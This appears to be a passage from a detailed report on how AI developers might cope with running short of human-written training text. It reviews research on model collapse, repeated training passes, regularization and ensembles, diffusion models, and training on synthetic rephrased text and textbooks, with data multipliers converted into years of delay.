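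The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but its conditions were unusually harsh. The model was tiny, and nobody filtered its output. The team generated text with beam search, which probably removed some variety because it looks for the most probable continuations. The runs that kept a tenth of the real data also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference. Even the worst models did much better on the articles than the original model had before any fine-tuning.

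### What the theorems require

When each generation's data replaces the last, collapse depends on how fast the sample grows. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, proved that the variance of a repeatedly refitted Gaussian falls to zero if the sample size grows linearly or more slowly, but stays above zero if it grows fast enough, for example by doubling each generation. Language training sets have grown by a constant factor each year for most of their history, so even the replacement model doesn't imply total collapse if that growth continues.

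Keeping old data makes a larger difference. Ott also studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. He gives a formula for the expected squared error when each generation's examples replace the previous ones. With ten inputs, 100 examples per generation and a noise variance of 1, this error rises by 0.11 every generation and reaches 11 after 100. If the examples accumulate instead, the error never exceeds 0.18.

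Turgeman and Tirer added fresh real data to the accumulating case, without marking which observations were real. They found that the fitted Gaussian converges on the true one if and only if a sum over all generations is infinite. Each generation adds to the sum the real share of its new batch multiplied by that batch's share of all data so far. Any fixed share of real data, even 1 per cent, meets this condition. With batches of equal size, the share can shrink towards zero, provided it does so very slowly.

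But convergence can be impractically slow. When less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to the amount of data, as it would with real data alone. When more than half is synthetic, it falls more slowly. Halving it then takes 32 times as much data if 90 per cent of each batch is synthetic, and 10¹⁵ times as much if 99 per cent is. If the total amount of data doubled every year, halving the squared error would take five years in the 90 per cent case, compared with one year with real data alone.

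Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern when they repeatedly trained an image generator on small photographs. The generator improved on its starting quality whenever some of the new images were real, but the improvement eventually stopped when a large share were synthetic. The Gaussian theorem doesn't predict this plateau.

The threshold of one half also appears in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study. The team considered a learner that has to find the cut-off between two classes on a line, and each time picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on all data so far. This standard method can stall once more than half of the new labels come from the previous model. Wherever that model is wrong, most new labels repeat its mistake, so correcting it would not improve the fit to the new data. The team also constructed algorithms that keep improving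 at any level of contamination, but did not consider how much computation they would need.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models can make it worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict Turgeman and Tirer, whose synthetic data comes from a model that keeps improving. If 1 per cent of the data instead comes from a source with a fixed bias, and nobody corrects for it, 1 per cent of that bias remains in the average however much data accumulates. Researchers also define collapse differently. Ott mentions at least eight definitions, some of which require the error to grow without limit. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, require only that the error be much larger than with the same amount of natural data.

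Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, conclude that stability takes more human data than earlier work implied. When models sample from their learned probabilities without sharpening or flattening them, the theorem guarantees stability with more than 2/δ² human examples per synthetic one, where δ is the probability of the rarest outcome. If that probability is one in a thousand, the ratio is two million to one. This ratio is sufficient but not necessary, so the result doesn't show that developers need anything like that much human data. In the same case, the equation behind the theorem pulls the model towards the human distribution at any positive ratio, although scarcer human data weakens the pull and leaves more room for training errors.

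Most of this work studies a single model that learns from its own output, but real models also learn from one another. Wu and colleagues represent such a system as a network of models and data sources. They found that a model's error stays under control if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. This explains why distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher's output, can work with no human data in the student's training set. The teacher learned from real data and stays fixed, so the student's errors don't feed back into it.

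### Checking the samples

The data-processing inequality applies only if synthetic text depends on the world only through the original human text. A checker with its own access to the truth breaks this condition, because its choice of which samples to keep adds information. In mathematics, the truth already follows from the axioms, so a checker adds computation rather than new information.

Suppose a model answers 30 per cent of questions correctly, and a checker passes 90 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or 79 per cent, are correct. If the next model learns to match that accuracy, a second round of checking raises the share to 97 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the two pass rates. If the checker instead passed half of the wrong answers, only 44 per cent of the answers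 that passed the first round would be correct.

This calculation treats all mistakes alike. If the checker always passes one kind of mistake, repeated rounds will make that mistake more common. And if the model never solves the hardest questions, they drop out of the training data and the next model trains only on easier ones.

*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites work showing that verification can lessen collapse if it is effective enough, while *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that biased selection can speed it up. Marchi and colleagues add that curation takes a lot of computation and depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. Synthetic data should therefore work best in fields where checks are reliable and take little computation, such as formal mathematics, where a proof checker tests every step.

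### How well the assumptions match practice

Replacement is the least realistic assumption. Developers can keep text they collected before chatbots existed and go back to it if newer data proves harmful. Contamination could therefore slow progress, but it seems unlikely to make new models worse than old ones. Even if human text grew by 10 per cent a year, discarding everything written since late 2022 would shrink the stock by about a third and bring a shortage forward by only about seven months.

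Turgeman and Tirer's model, in which unlabelled synthetic data is added to a growing stock, describes the web fairly well. If the Pew Research Center's figure of over a third for pages dated after ChatGPT's release is roughly right, the synthetic share of new web text is still below the threshold of one half, though it may not stay there for long. The model leaves out some things that help, such as people choosing which outputs to publish and developers filtering the data afterwards.

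Synthetic data that developers make on purpose is different because they know where it came from, so they can check it, limit its share, or give it less weight than human text. Amin and colleagues showed that unequal weights can work better than a plain average when contamination is heavy. Much of this data also comes from a fixed teacher model, which is closer to the stable sources in Wu and colleagues' work than to a model that keeps training on its own output.

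The theorems on Gaussian fitting also measure success by how closely a model reproduces the original distribution. That measure suits rare facts, minority languages and unusual styles, which a model should not forget, but it is less suitable for skills where the aim is to outperform people. AlphaZero's games are not typical of human chess, and a model whose outputs narrow towards correct proofs becomes better at proving theorems even though it loses variety. Theory therefore allows synthetic data to take models beyond human ability where reliable checks exist, but none of these theorems predicts how large the gain would be or how soon it would come.

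## Experiments on reusing a fixed stock of text

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. Researchers call each pass through a dataset an epoch, and before 2023 developers trained most large language models for only one. Experiments since then have measured how much additional epochs improve a model and how changes to the training method can increase that improvement.

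### Repeated passes

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, counting repeats. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on four passes over 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size on a single pass over 178 billion. The loss was only 0.5 per cent higher for the model trained on repeated text.

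The gains faded with more passes. The team described this with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same result:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that the team estimated at 15.4. The formula assumes that a model learns a fixed fraction of the text's remaining information on each pass, so each repeat is worth about 6 per cent less than the one before.

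Suppose a developer has 10 trillion unique tokens and trains on them four times. Then R is 3, e^(−3/15.4) is 0.823, and D′ is 10 + 10 × 15.4 × 0.177, or 37 trillion. The model processes 40 trillion tokens and gains as much as it would from 37 trillion fresh ones. Sixteen passes would be equivalent to 106 trillion fresh tokens, and no number of passes would be equivalent to more than 164 trillion.

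Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so these gains can't be added to it. Villalobos and colleagues used this work to estimate a gain of a factor of 3 to 15, then lowered the upper limit to 5 because more passes than that would use compute very inefficiently.

The formula also assumes that repetition never does harm, and the team left out runs in which it clearly did. A model trained on the same text too many times overfits, meaning it memorises accidental details and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a constant and N is the number of parameters, so it is greatest for large models trained on small datasets.

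To test a fuller version, they used each law to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of compute, then trained the resulting models. The 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. Their own law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model reached 17.7.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly by comparing training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average repeat fell to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes, whereas the 2023 formula implies about 25. With 300 tokens per parameter, the same drop took about ten passes, so the small, heavily trained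 models that companies like to serve should tolerate more repetition.

The two results are much closer for four passes. In a separate set of runs on a billion tokens, Chai and Xiong found that over four passes, a repeated token was worth 0.81 of a fresh one for a small model and 0.59 for a larger one. At those rates, four passes over 10 trillion tokens would be worth 28 to 34 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 37 trillion by the formula. Models also did considerably worse when they went over one part of the corpus several times before moving on to the next.

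### Regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model trained on 200 million tokens of web text could get if compute were unlimited. They first tuned the number of passes over the data and the model size in the usual way. The best loss was 3.75. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million because it overfitted.

They then increased weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. Patterns that recur throughout the text repeatedly counteract this shrinkage, so they influence the model more than details that appear once. Weight decay is a form of regularization, which means a measure against overfitting. The usual value is 0.1, but the larger models did best at 3.2, about 30 times as much. With this change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve approached 3.43 as model size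 went to infinity.

Ensembles did better still. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same text from different random starting points. Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models levelled off at 3.34, or at 3.27 when each model made more passes over the text with less weight decay. The team estimated that the limit would be 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew to infinity. One theory of why ensembles help is that a single model tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the text, while separately trained models pick up different ones.

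The usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. The paper's headline data multiplier is this 5.17, which depends on extrapolating to infinite compute. The best ensemble the team actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, had a multiplier of 3.75, and the best single model had 2.09. All three multipliers are relative to a recipe that already repeats its text, so these gains, unlike those from repetition, could extend Epoch AI's stock.

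An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as a single model, but distillation removes most of that computation. The team had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for a single regularized model, so it kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement.

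Distillation helped even when the teacher was a single model no larger than the student. The generated text contained no new facts, but it helped the student learn more from the original text, and no one had to prompt a model to rewrite the documents.

In the paper's mathematics experiment, the team continued training an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical collection of 73 billion. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the whole collection scored 39.2 per cent. The team counts this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, the largest in the paper.

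Some of that gain probably comes from the settings of the comparison run. Reducing the batch size alone (the amount of text a model processes between updates) raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. The run on 73 billion tokens kept the original settings, so a smaller batch might have raised its score too.

### Further gains in 2026

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that batch size matters a great deal when text repeats. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a billion unique tokens, reducing the batch from 512 sequences to 64 lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 2.98 and raised the optimal number of passes from 8 to 20. Small batches make each update noisier, which probably makes memorizing harder. The loss fell to 2.95 and the optimal number of passes rose to 32 when Min also cut the documents into new sequences on every pass and shared and regularized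 the parameters that represent individual tokens.

Results like this suggest that much of the harm from repetition comes from poor training settings. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) followed the recipe of Lovelace and colleagues on 100 million tokens and found that the loss fell to 3.35 and then rose as compute increased. When they tuned the settings for each model size and number of passes, and added ensembles, the loss fell below 3.20 and kept falling as compute increased. Lovelace and colleagues had also found that strong weight decay reduces the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

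In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested masked-input regularization, in which the model trains on each text as usual and also on a copy with random tokens hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but it takes extra compute because every batch requires a second calculation.

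Xu and colleagues also found a fault in the Chinchilla law, which implies that a shortage of text raises every model's loss by the same amount. In their experiments it raised the loss of larger models more, so extra text helps a large model more than the law implies. Their alternative, SoftQ, links the law's terms for model size and data, and it fitted the results substantially better.

The highest multipliers for training from scratch come from Slowrun, a competition to train the best model on 100 million tokens. An ensemble of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters each, trained for 256 passes in total, reached a multiplier of about 10. *q0* (2026) raised this to about 12 with the same number of passes by combining versions of a model saved at different points in training. Almost four times as many passes (960) increased the multiplier by only about 8 per cent more, to 12.9.

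### Diffusion language models

An ordinary, autoregressive language model predicts each token from those before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, in any order. Each pass hides different tokens, so one document can supply many different training examples.

In 2025, diffusion models appeared to have a major advantage when text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that they overtook ordinary (autoregressive) models after enough passes over the same data. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same with about 150 passes over 10 billion unique tokens of Python code. They argued that adding noise to an ordinary model's input helps but can't close the gap.

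Xu and colleagues noticed that the earlier comparisons used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. At that setting they reproduced diffusion's advantage, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the ordinary model. With strong weight decay, most of the difference disappeared, and the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the ordinary model. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because the diffusion figure is only an upper limit on the model's true loss. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also reports that ordinary models do as well or better with suitable regularization, and it attributes diffusion's benefit mainly to the random hiding of tokens.

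Diffusion models may still tolerate more repetition. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicts that one with 10 billion parameters could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before getting worse. That would take nearly seven times as much compute as DeepSeek's larger model. In a single pass, diffusion models need two to five times as much data as ordinary ones, so some of their extra passes only make up for that difference. There is little evidence that they would postpone a data shortage for longer than a well-regularized ordinary model would.

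### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Developers usually repeat some parts of a corpus more than others. They often have only a small amount of valuable text, such as mathematics or a less common language, and mix it with plentiful web text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*. They could repeat the scarce text 15 to 20 times before it stopped helping, because the fresh text around it limited overfitting.

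Their scaling law for mixtures applies the 2023 formula only to the scarce text and counts all the plentiful text at full value. Researchers can use it to estimate the best proportions for a larger model from small runs. In their main example, with 50 million tokens of German and unlimited English, the best share of German fell from 9.5 per cent for the smallest model to 1.9 per cent for a model five times larger, because larger models memorise faster.

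Repetition did not make up for an overly strict filter. Models that repeated only the best 1 per cent of a web corpus reached a loss of 2.80 on high-quality text, while models that used most of the best 10 per cent, with fewer repeats, reached 2.33.

### The gap between models and people

Estimates of how much language people encounter vary severalfold. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), from a contest to train models on at most 100 million words, estimates that a child encounters 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an average of 350 million words for a college-age person.

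The small language model in *Reading Without a Reader* learned from about 2,300 times as many words as a 13-year-old. A fivefold data multiplier would reduce that gap to about 450-fold, and the Slowrun record of 12.9 to about 180-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these methods would close between a fifth and a third of the gap. Closing all of it would offset about 11 years of growth in data needs, though text alone may not be enough to do that. The true gap in grammar may be smaller, since a larger model making many passes could perhaps have learned as much from less text.

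Regularization may also fail to give models the growing efficiency with which children learn words. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how vocabulary grows with the amount of language heard or read. Children learned progressively more words from the same amount of input, but language models did not, even when trained on speech addressed to children. The paper suggests that this growing efficiency could explain why children need so much less data. Multiplying a model's data efficiency by a constant factor throughout training would not reproduce this acceleration.

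### The multipliers in years

The table converts each result into the time by which it would postpone a shortage if data needs double every year.

| Method | Unique tokens in the experiment | Data multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes instead of one (2023 formula) | up to 178 billion | 3.7 | 1.9 years, already in Epoch AI's estimate |
| Masked inputs | 200 to 400 million | 1.3 | 5 months |
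| Strong weight decay, one model | 200 million | 2.1 | 1.1 years |
| Strong weight decay, five models | 200 million | 3.75 | 1.9 years |
| The same with infinite compute | 200 million | 5.17 | 2.4 years |
| Slowrun record | 100 million | 12.9 | 3.7 years |
| Continued training on mathematics | 4 billion | 17.5 | 4.1 years, for that subject only |

The delays can't be added, because the methods overlap and the experiments used different baselines. The five-month delay from masked inputs might add to the gain from an ensemble, but Xu and colleagues tested masking only on single models.

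### From millions of tokens to trillions

All the large multipliers come from very small datasets. Kim and colleagues repeated their main experiment with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They expect the multiplier to stay about the same as datasets grow, because the fitted curves for their recipes have nearly equal exponents (0.23 to 0.24) and nearly equal floors (1.89 to 1.96). However, DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000 times their largest dataset.

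Small errors in those curves matter a lot at full scale. At 200 million tokens, the usual recipe and the best one differ by 0.58 in loss. If the difference shrinks at the fitted rate, it will be less than 0.05 at 10 trillion tokens. The fitted floors differ by up to 0.07, so an error of that size could eliminate the gain or more than double it. The experiments can't establish that the multiplier will still be five at that scale, though they don't show that it disappears.

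Some evidence supports the extrapolation. Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of repeats and the ratio of parameters to unique tokens, and hardly at all on model size. If that holds at larger scales, experiments with a small model and a billion tokens are a fair guide to training a model 10,000 times larger on 10 trillion tokens. The four-pass result needs the least extrapolation, since Muennighoff and colleagues tested it on 44 billion unique tokens.

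The best settings change with scale, however. Baron and colleagues fitted a formula in which the best weight decay falls about threefold whenever the model and dataset both grow tenfold. They tested it on runs with up to 16 times as much compute as the runs used to fit it, but extrapolating to a leading model is a far larger step. Min also notes that these experiments used dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and that mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's might behave differently.

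Training time also limits how often text can be reused. Min extrapolated to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens, and estimated that the best result would come after about 214 passes. With small batches, this would require 340 million sequential updates, which would take 22.6 years on about 6,100 Nvidia H100 chips. Min calls these figures illustrative. At that speed, a nine-month run, the longest that Epoch AI expects to be economic, would complete seven passes. Eight times as many chips would raise that to about 27. Larger batches would allow more passes in the same time, but each pass would help less.

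The methods also need a great deal of compute. In the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, each of the five models was 140 times the size given by the 20-token rule for 200 million tokens, and by the team's rule of thumb each made 16 passes. Together they used 11,200 times the compute of a single pass by one model of the prescribed size. The same design with 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate for the run that would use the whole stock of human text. One regularized model making eight passes would take about 3 × 10²⁸. Compute grows with the square of the dataset's size, so both figures would be a hundred times higher for the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens in the full stock.

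Developers are therefore unlikely to get the full multiplier on general web text by the time it runs short, although smaller models and fewer passes would give them part of it. Specialised collections take far less compute to reuse. For 100 billion tokens of mathematics or expert writing, the five-model design would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three times what DeepSeek used for its larger model. These methods could relieve shortages of high-quality text years before they make much difference to the total supply.

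## Experiments on training with machine-written text

A developer who wants to train a model on the same content several times can have a language model rewrite the text, so that each pass uses different words. A language model can also write new documents, such as textbooks. Experiments since 2025 have measured how much each kind of text helps and how much human writing a training set still needs.

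### Rephrased pages and synthetic textbooks

Rephrasing changes a document's wording or form but keeps its content. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web page selling a cooling part for old Porsche sports cars. The page repeats its title several times and runs together sales claims, colours and model years. The researchers gave pages like this to Mistral 7B, a small open model, with one of two instructions.

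1. Write a full article with the same content in the style of Wikipedia. Mistral turned the Porsche page into three short paragraphs that give the same facts in complete sentences, with some added praise for the product.
2. Convert the page into questions and answers. Mistral asked, for example, which finishes are available, and answered that they are silver aluminium and black.

The output doesn't always make sense. In the second version, Mistral also generated a question about how much cooling area the original part has, with the answer that it has 100 per cent more than the original part.

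To generate a textbook, the model takes only a topic from the page. It outlines a ten-chapter book for one of four audiences, from schoolchildren to experts, then writes each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers. From the Porsche page, it might outline a book on engine cooling and fill it with physics that isn't on the page, so most of the content would come from the model's memory. Mistakes in the outline can carry over into the chapters. In the researchers' sample outline for a book about a baseball team's spring training, Mistral listed the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two training fields.

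### Mixing ratios and the web baseline

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed each kind of synthetic text with web pages in different proportions and measured the loss on human writing such as books, scientific papers, legal opinions and film subtitles.

| Training text | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
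| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger datasets |
| Rephrased only | No significant gain |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

The team then trained about 400 of these models on a finer range of mixtures. The best share of article-style text was about 30 per cent at every scale they tried. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50 per cent in small runs to 30 per cent in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5 per cent in small runs and rose with scale, but generally stayed below the share for rephrased text.

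Training on a mixture of web pages and rephrased text gives better results than training on either alone, which is perhaps surprising. This may be partly because every source lacks some words that appear in the test texts, and models do badly on those words. Rephrasing narrows the vocabulary slightly further. But vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because the unmixed web pages were closest to the test texts in word frequency and still gave worse results than the mixtures.

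The speed-up of 5 to 10 times depends heavily on the baseline, which was unfiltered web text. Much of the gain may come from turning messy pages into clean prose, and Kang and colleagues compare article-style rephrasing to aggressive filtering. Developers already filter their web text, and Epoch AI's estimate of the stock excludes low-quality pages. The speed-up also measures how many tokens a model trains on, which can differ from how much human text the developer needs. A rephrased page averages about 550 tokens, but the original can have up to 2,000, and a developer short of text has to count the originals too.

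*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared rephrased web pages with a harder baseline, a carefully selected web collection called DCLM. The team trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. DCLM scored 13.8. Of eight rephrasing instructions from earlier work, only one clearly beat it; that instruction turned pages into varied questions and answers and scored 14.6. Ordinary paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.1. The team's own four instructions all beat DCLM, scoring 15.3 for mathematical word problems, 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for lists of common questions and 14.3 for tutorials.

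Changing the form of text that is already good can make it more useful for training, but simply rewording it seems to help little. Some of the gain from changing the form may come from the tests, since Niklaus and colleagues warn that scores can improve because the training text resembles the format of the benchmarks. Training on tables raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points but lowered scores on everyday common sense. The resemblance may also explain why their best synthetic share was 60 to 80 per cent, at least twice the share that Kang and colleagues found using loss on human writing.

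Rephrasing might also make usable some of the text that developers now discard. Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality web set with rewritten low-quality pages, and the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. If that held at full scale, developers could double their supply of usable text by mixing the two in equal parts, which would postpone a shortage by a year. Rewritten low-quality pages would still be a second choice, because rewritten high-quality pages scored higher, at 14.3.

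Both studies found that models trained on a mixture did better than models trained on synthetic text alone, but *It's All Training* (2026) provides a counterexample. It describes models of up to 600 million parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with 13 billion, trained entirely on a synthetic collection called SYNTH. A 600-million-parameter model trained on web text scored more than ten points below its SYNTH counterpart, even after fine-tuning. But when Niklaus and colleagues tested the 2025 release of SYNTH in their own setup, it scored 10.0, well below DCLM. The SYNTH models learn to follow instructions during pre-training, so tests of that ability favour them, whereas Niklaus and colleagues used tests suited to models that have only learned to continue text.

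### Many versions of one document

A developer who has run out of new documents can generate many versions of each old one. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps, starting with 164,000 web documents containing 200 million tokens. The baseline is a model with 300 million parameters and a loss of 3.55, trained with the best number of passes over the data and the best weight decay. The gains below are therefore in addition to those from repetition and regularization.

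The team had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produce up to 32 pieces of text for each document, and tried three ways of using them.

- Simple rephrasing treats the rewritten versions as separate documents and shuffles them.
- Stitching joins all the versions of a document, with the original at the end, into one long "megadoc".
- The "latent thoughts" method cuts the original into pieces and inserts a passage of reasoning at each cut, explaining how the next part follows from what came before.

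With simple rephrasing, the loss fell to 3.41 at 32 versions per document. To convert this into a data multiplier, the team used a formula for the baseline's loss when trained on D tokens:

L = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89

The excess loss over the floor of 1.89 falls from 1.66 to 1.52, a ratio of 1.09. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.23 gives about 1.47, close to the published multiplier of 1.48. The multiplier was 1.64 for stitching and 1.80 for latent thoughts.

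Simple rephrasing had almost stopped helping by 32 versions of each document. The rewritten versions averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, so the generator had written about 18 times as much text as the original collection contained. All of this text was worth less than half a collection of fresh documents. This means a developer can't make up for a shortage simply by running the rewriter for longer. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found a similar limit when teaching a larger, 8-billion-parameter model the contents of a small set of documents. Gains levelled off as synthetic text grew towards 700 million tokens, even with a stronger generator.

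Gains from long documents, or megadocs, showed fewer signs of levelling off. The advantage of megadocs over simple rephrasing grew from 0.02 in loss with four generations per document to 0.07 with 32, the most tested. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models could train on megadocs for about five times as many steps without overfitting. When they kept the training settings that suited simple rephrasing, megadocs still helped, but their advantage no longer grew.

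Models did slightly better when the original came after its rewritten versions in a megadoc than when it came before them. Rewrites usually leave out details, so predicting the original from a rewrite is harder than the reverse, and the team suspects that models learn more from the harder task.

The computing needed to write the text is a smaller obstacle. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens of rephrased text in about 14,700 GPU-hours on H100 chips, using a generator with 1.7 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 trillion tokens would take about 4,200 chips running for a month. Training a model on that text would take far more computing.

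The table converts the multipliers into time, with data needs doubling every year.

| Method | Baseline | Multiplier | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third rephrased text | Unfiltered web text | 5 to 10 | 2.3 to 3.3 years, partly gained by filtering already |
| 32 rephrased versions, shuffled | Filtered text, repeated with regularization | 1.48 | 7 months |
| 32 rephrased versions, stitched | The same | 1.64 | 9 months |
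| 32 passages of reasoning | The same | 1.80 | 10 months |

The three shorter delays might add to the delays from ensembles. Kim and colleagues (2026) estimated that rephrasing lowers the best loss an ensemble can reach by at least 0.12. By their formula, that reduction corresponds to a further multiplier of about 1.5.

### Synthetic text and model size

All these experiments are small, so it matters whether larger models gain more or less from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerate less of it. They fixed the dataset at 50 billion tokens, trained models with up to 3 billion parameters and extrapolated the curves to 400 billion parameters. As models grew, those trained only on rephrased text fell behind those trained on web text, and a mixture with two thirds rephrased text became slightly worse than one with one third.

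The *K2-Horizon* team reached a similar conclusion when choosing its training mixture. Among models with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture heavy in question-and-answer and instruction data averaged 40.5 across 13 benchmarks, while one heavy in web text averaged 36.6. The team then used a set of small runs to predict scores for a model with 31 billion parameters, and the web-heavy mixture was predicted to do better, with 57.4 against 55.1. The team chose the web-heavy mixture based on this prediction, although the prediction extrapolated to about 340 times as many tokens as the largest run used for its loss curves.

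Two other studies suggest the opposite. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best synthetic share rose from about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. The larger model's best share may be higher still, since 25 per cent was the most tried. Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with a model five times larger, and all three methods reduced its loss by at least 0.06 more than they had for the small one.

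The difference may come from how scarce the human text was. Kang and colleagues trained their models on a single pass over their data. Kim and colleagues had only 200 million tokens and repeated them many times. Such repetition makes large models overfit, so a large model had more to gain from variety. *Continually self-improving AI* also treats synthetic text as a supplement once repetition brings diminishing returns. If this explanation is right, synthetic text will become more useful to large models as fresh human text runs short.

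### Synthetic text in published recipes

Microsoft's Phi models, first released in 2023, were the first well-known models to rely on synthetic textbooks. Kang and colleagues report that the developers of Phi-4, a later version, credited synthetic text with improving its reasoning but acknowledged weak factual grounding and a greater risk of invented facts. These weaknesses are consistent with how synthetic textbooks are made, since the model that writes them supplies most of the facts from memory.

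Developers of large open models have since used far more synthetic text, much of it based on existing documents. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, drawn from a 20-trillion-token mixture. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text.

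*K2-Horizon* used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. One of its methods, which falls between rephrasing and writing textbooks, started with about 6 million questions and eight web documents retrieved for each. A model then wrote new texts from these documents in prescribed forms, such as a legal memorandum, a lesson plan or an argument from first principles. These texts, which total 3.18 trillion tokens, could combine facts from several pages while still drawing on sources.

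Repetition was a constant problem at this scale. When the team asked a model to write programming exercises, 73 per cent ended by wishing the reader good luck. The team removed those endings and varied its instructions. It also measured how far the text could be compressed, because repetitive text compresses more. An early version was much more repetitive than human writing, but the final version came close to ordinary web text.

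The team left most of this text unchecked. It argued that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict checking would discard those steps and reduce variety.

Several developers now train their models on some of the same synthetic datasets. Nvidia's public Nemotron data includes trillions of tokens of rephrased web pages and generated questions, and the K2-Horizon and Motif 3 teams both trained on parts of it. A mistake or stylistic habit in a shared dataset can therefore spread to models from different companies.

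These recipes show that developers can train capable models with trillions of synthetic tokens, but they give little indication of how much the synthetic text contributed. Measuring this would require training a second large model without it, which would be very expensive. Sirovatka and colleagues credit their model's results to how they selected and prepared the data as a whole, and they also used a new method for balancing the model's experts. The K2-Horizon team compared three mixtures, but even the one with the most web text drew about two fifths of its tokens from synthetic reasoning, code and planning data.

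The K2-Horizon team removed documents that overlapped with its benchmark questions, but its method can't detect questions that a model has paraphrased or translated. Synthetic text could therefore raise some scores without making the trained model more capable.

### A stronger teacher or better use of the same text

Machine-written text could help a model in two ways. It may contain information that the model being trained lacks, or it may reword existing text in a way that helps the model learn more from it. The first lets other developers catch up with the leader, but only the second helps the developer of the most advanced model, which has no stronger model to learn from.

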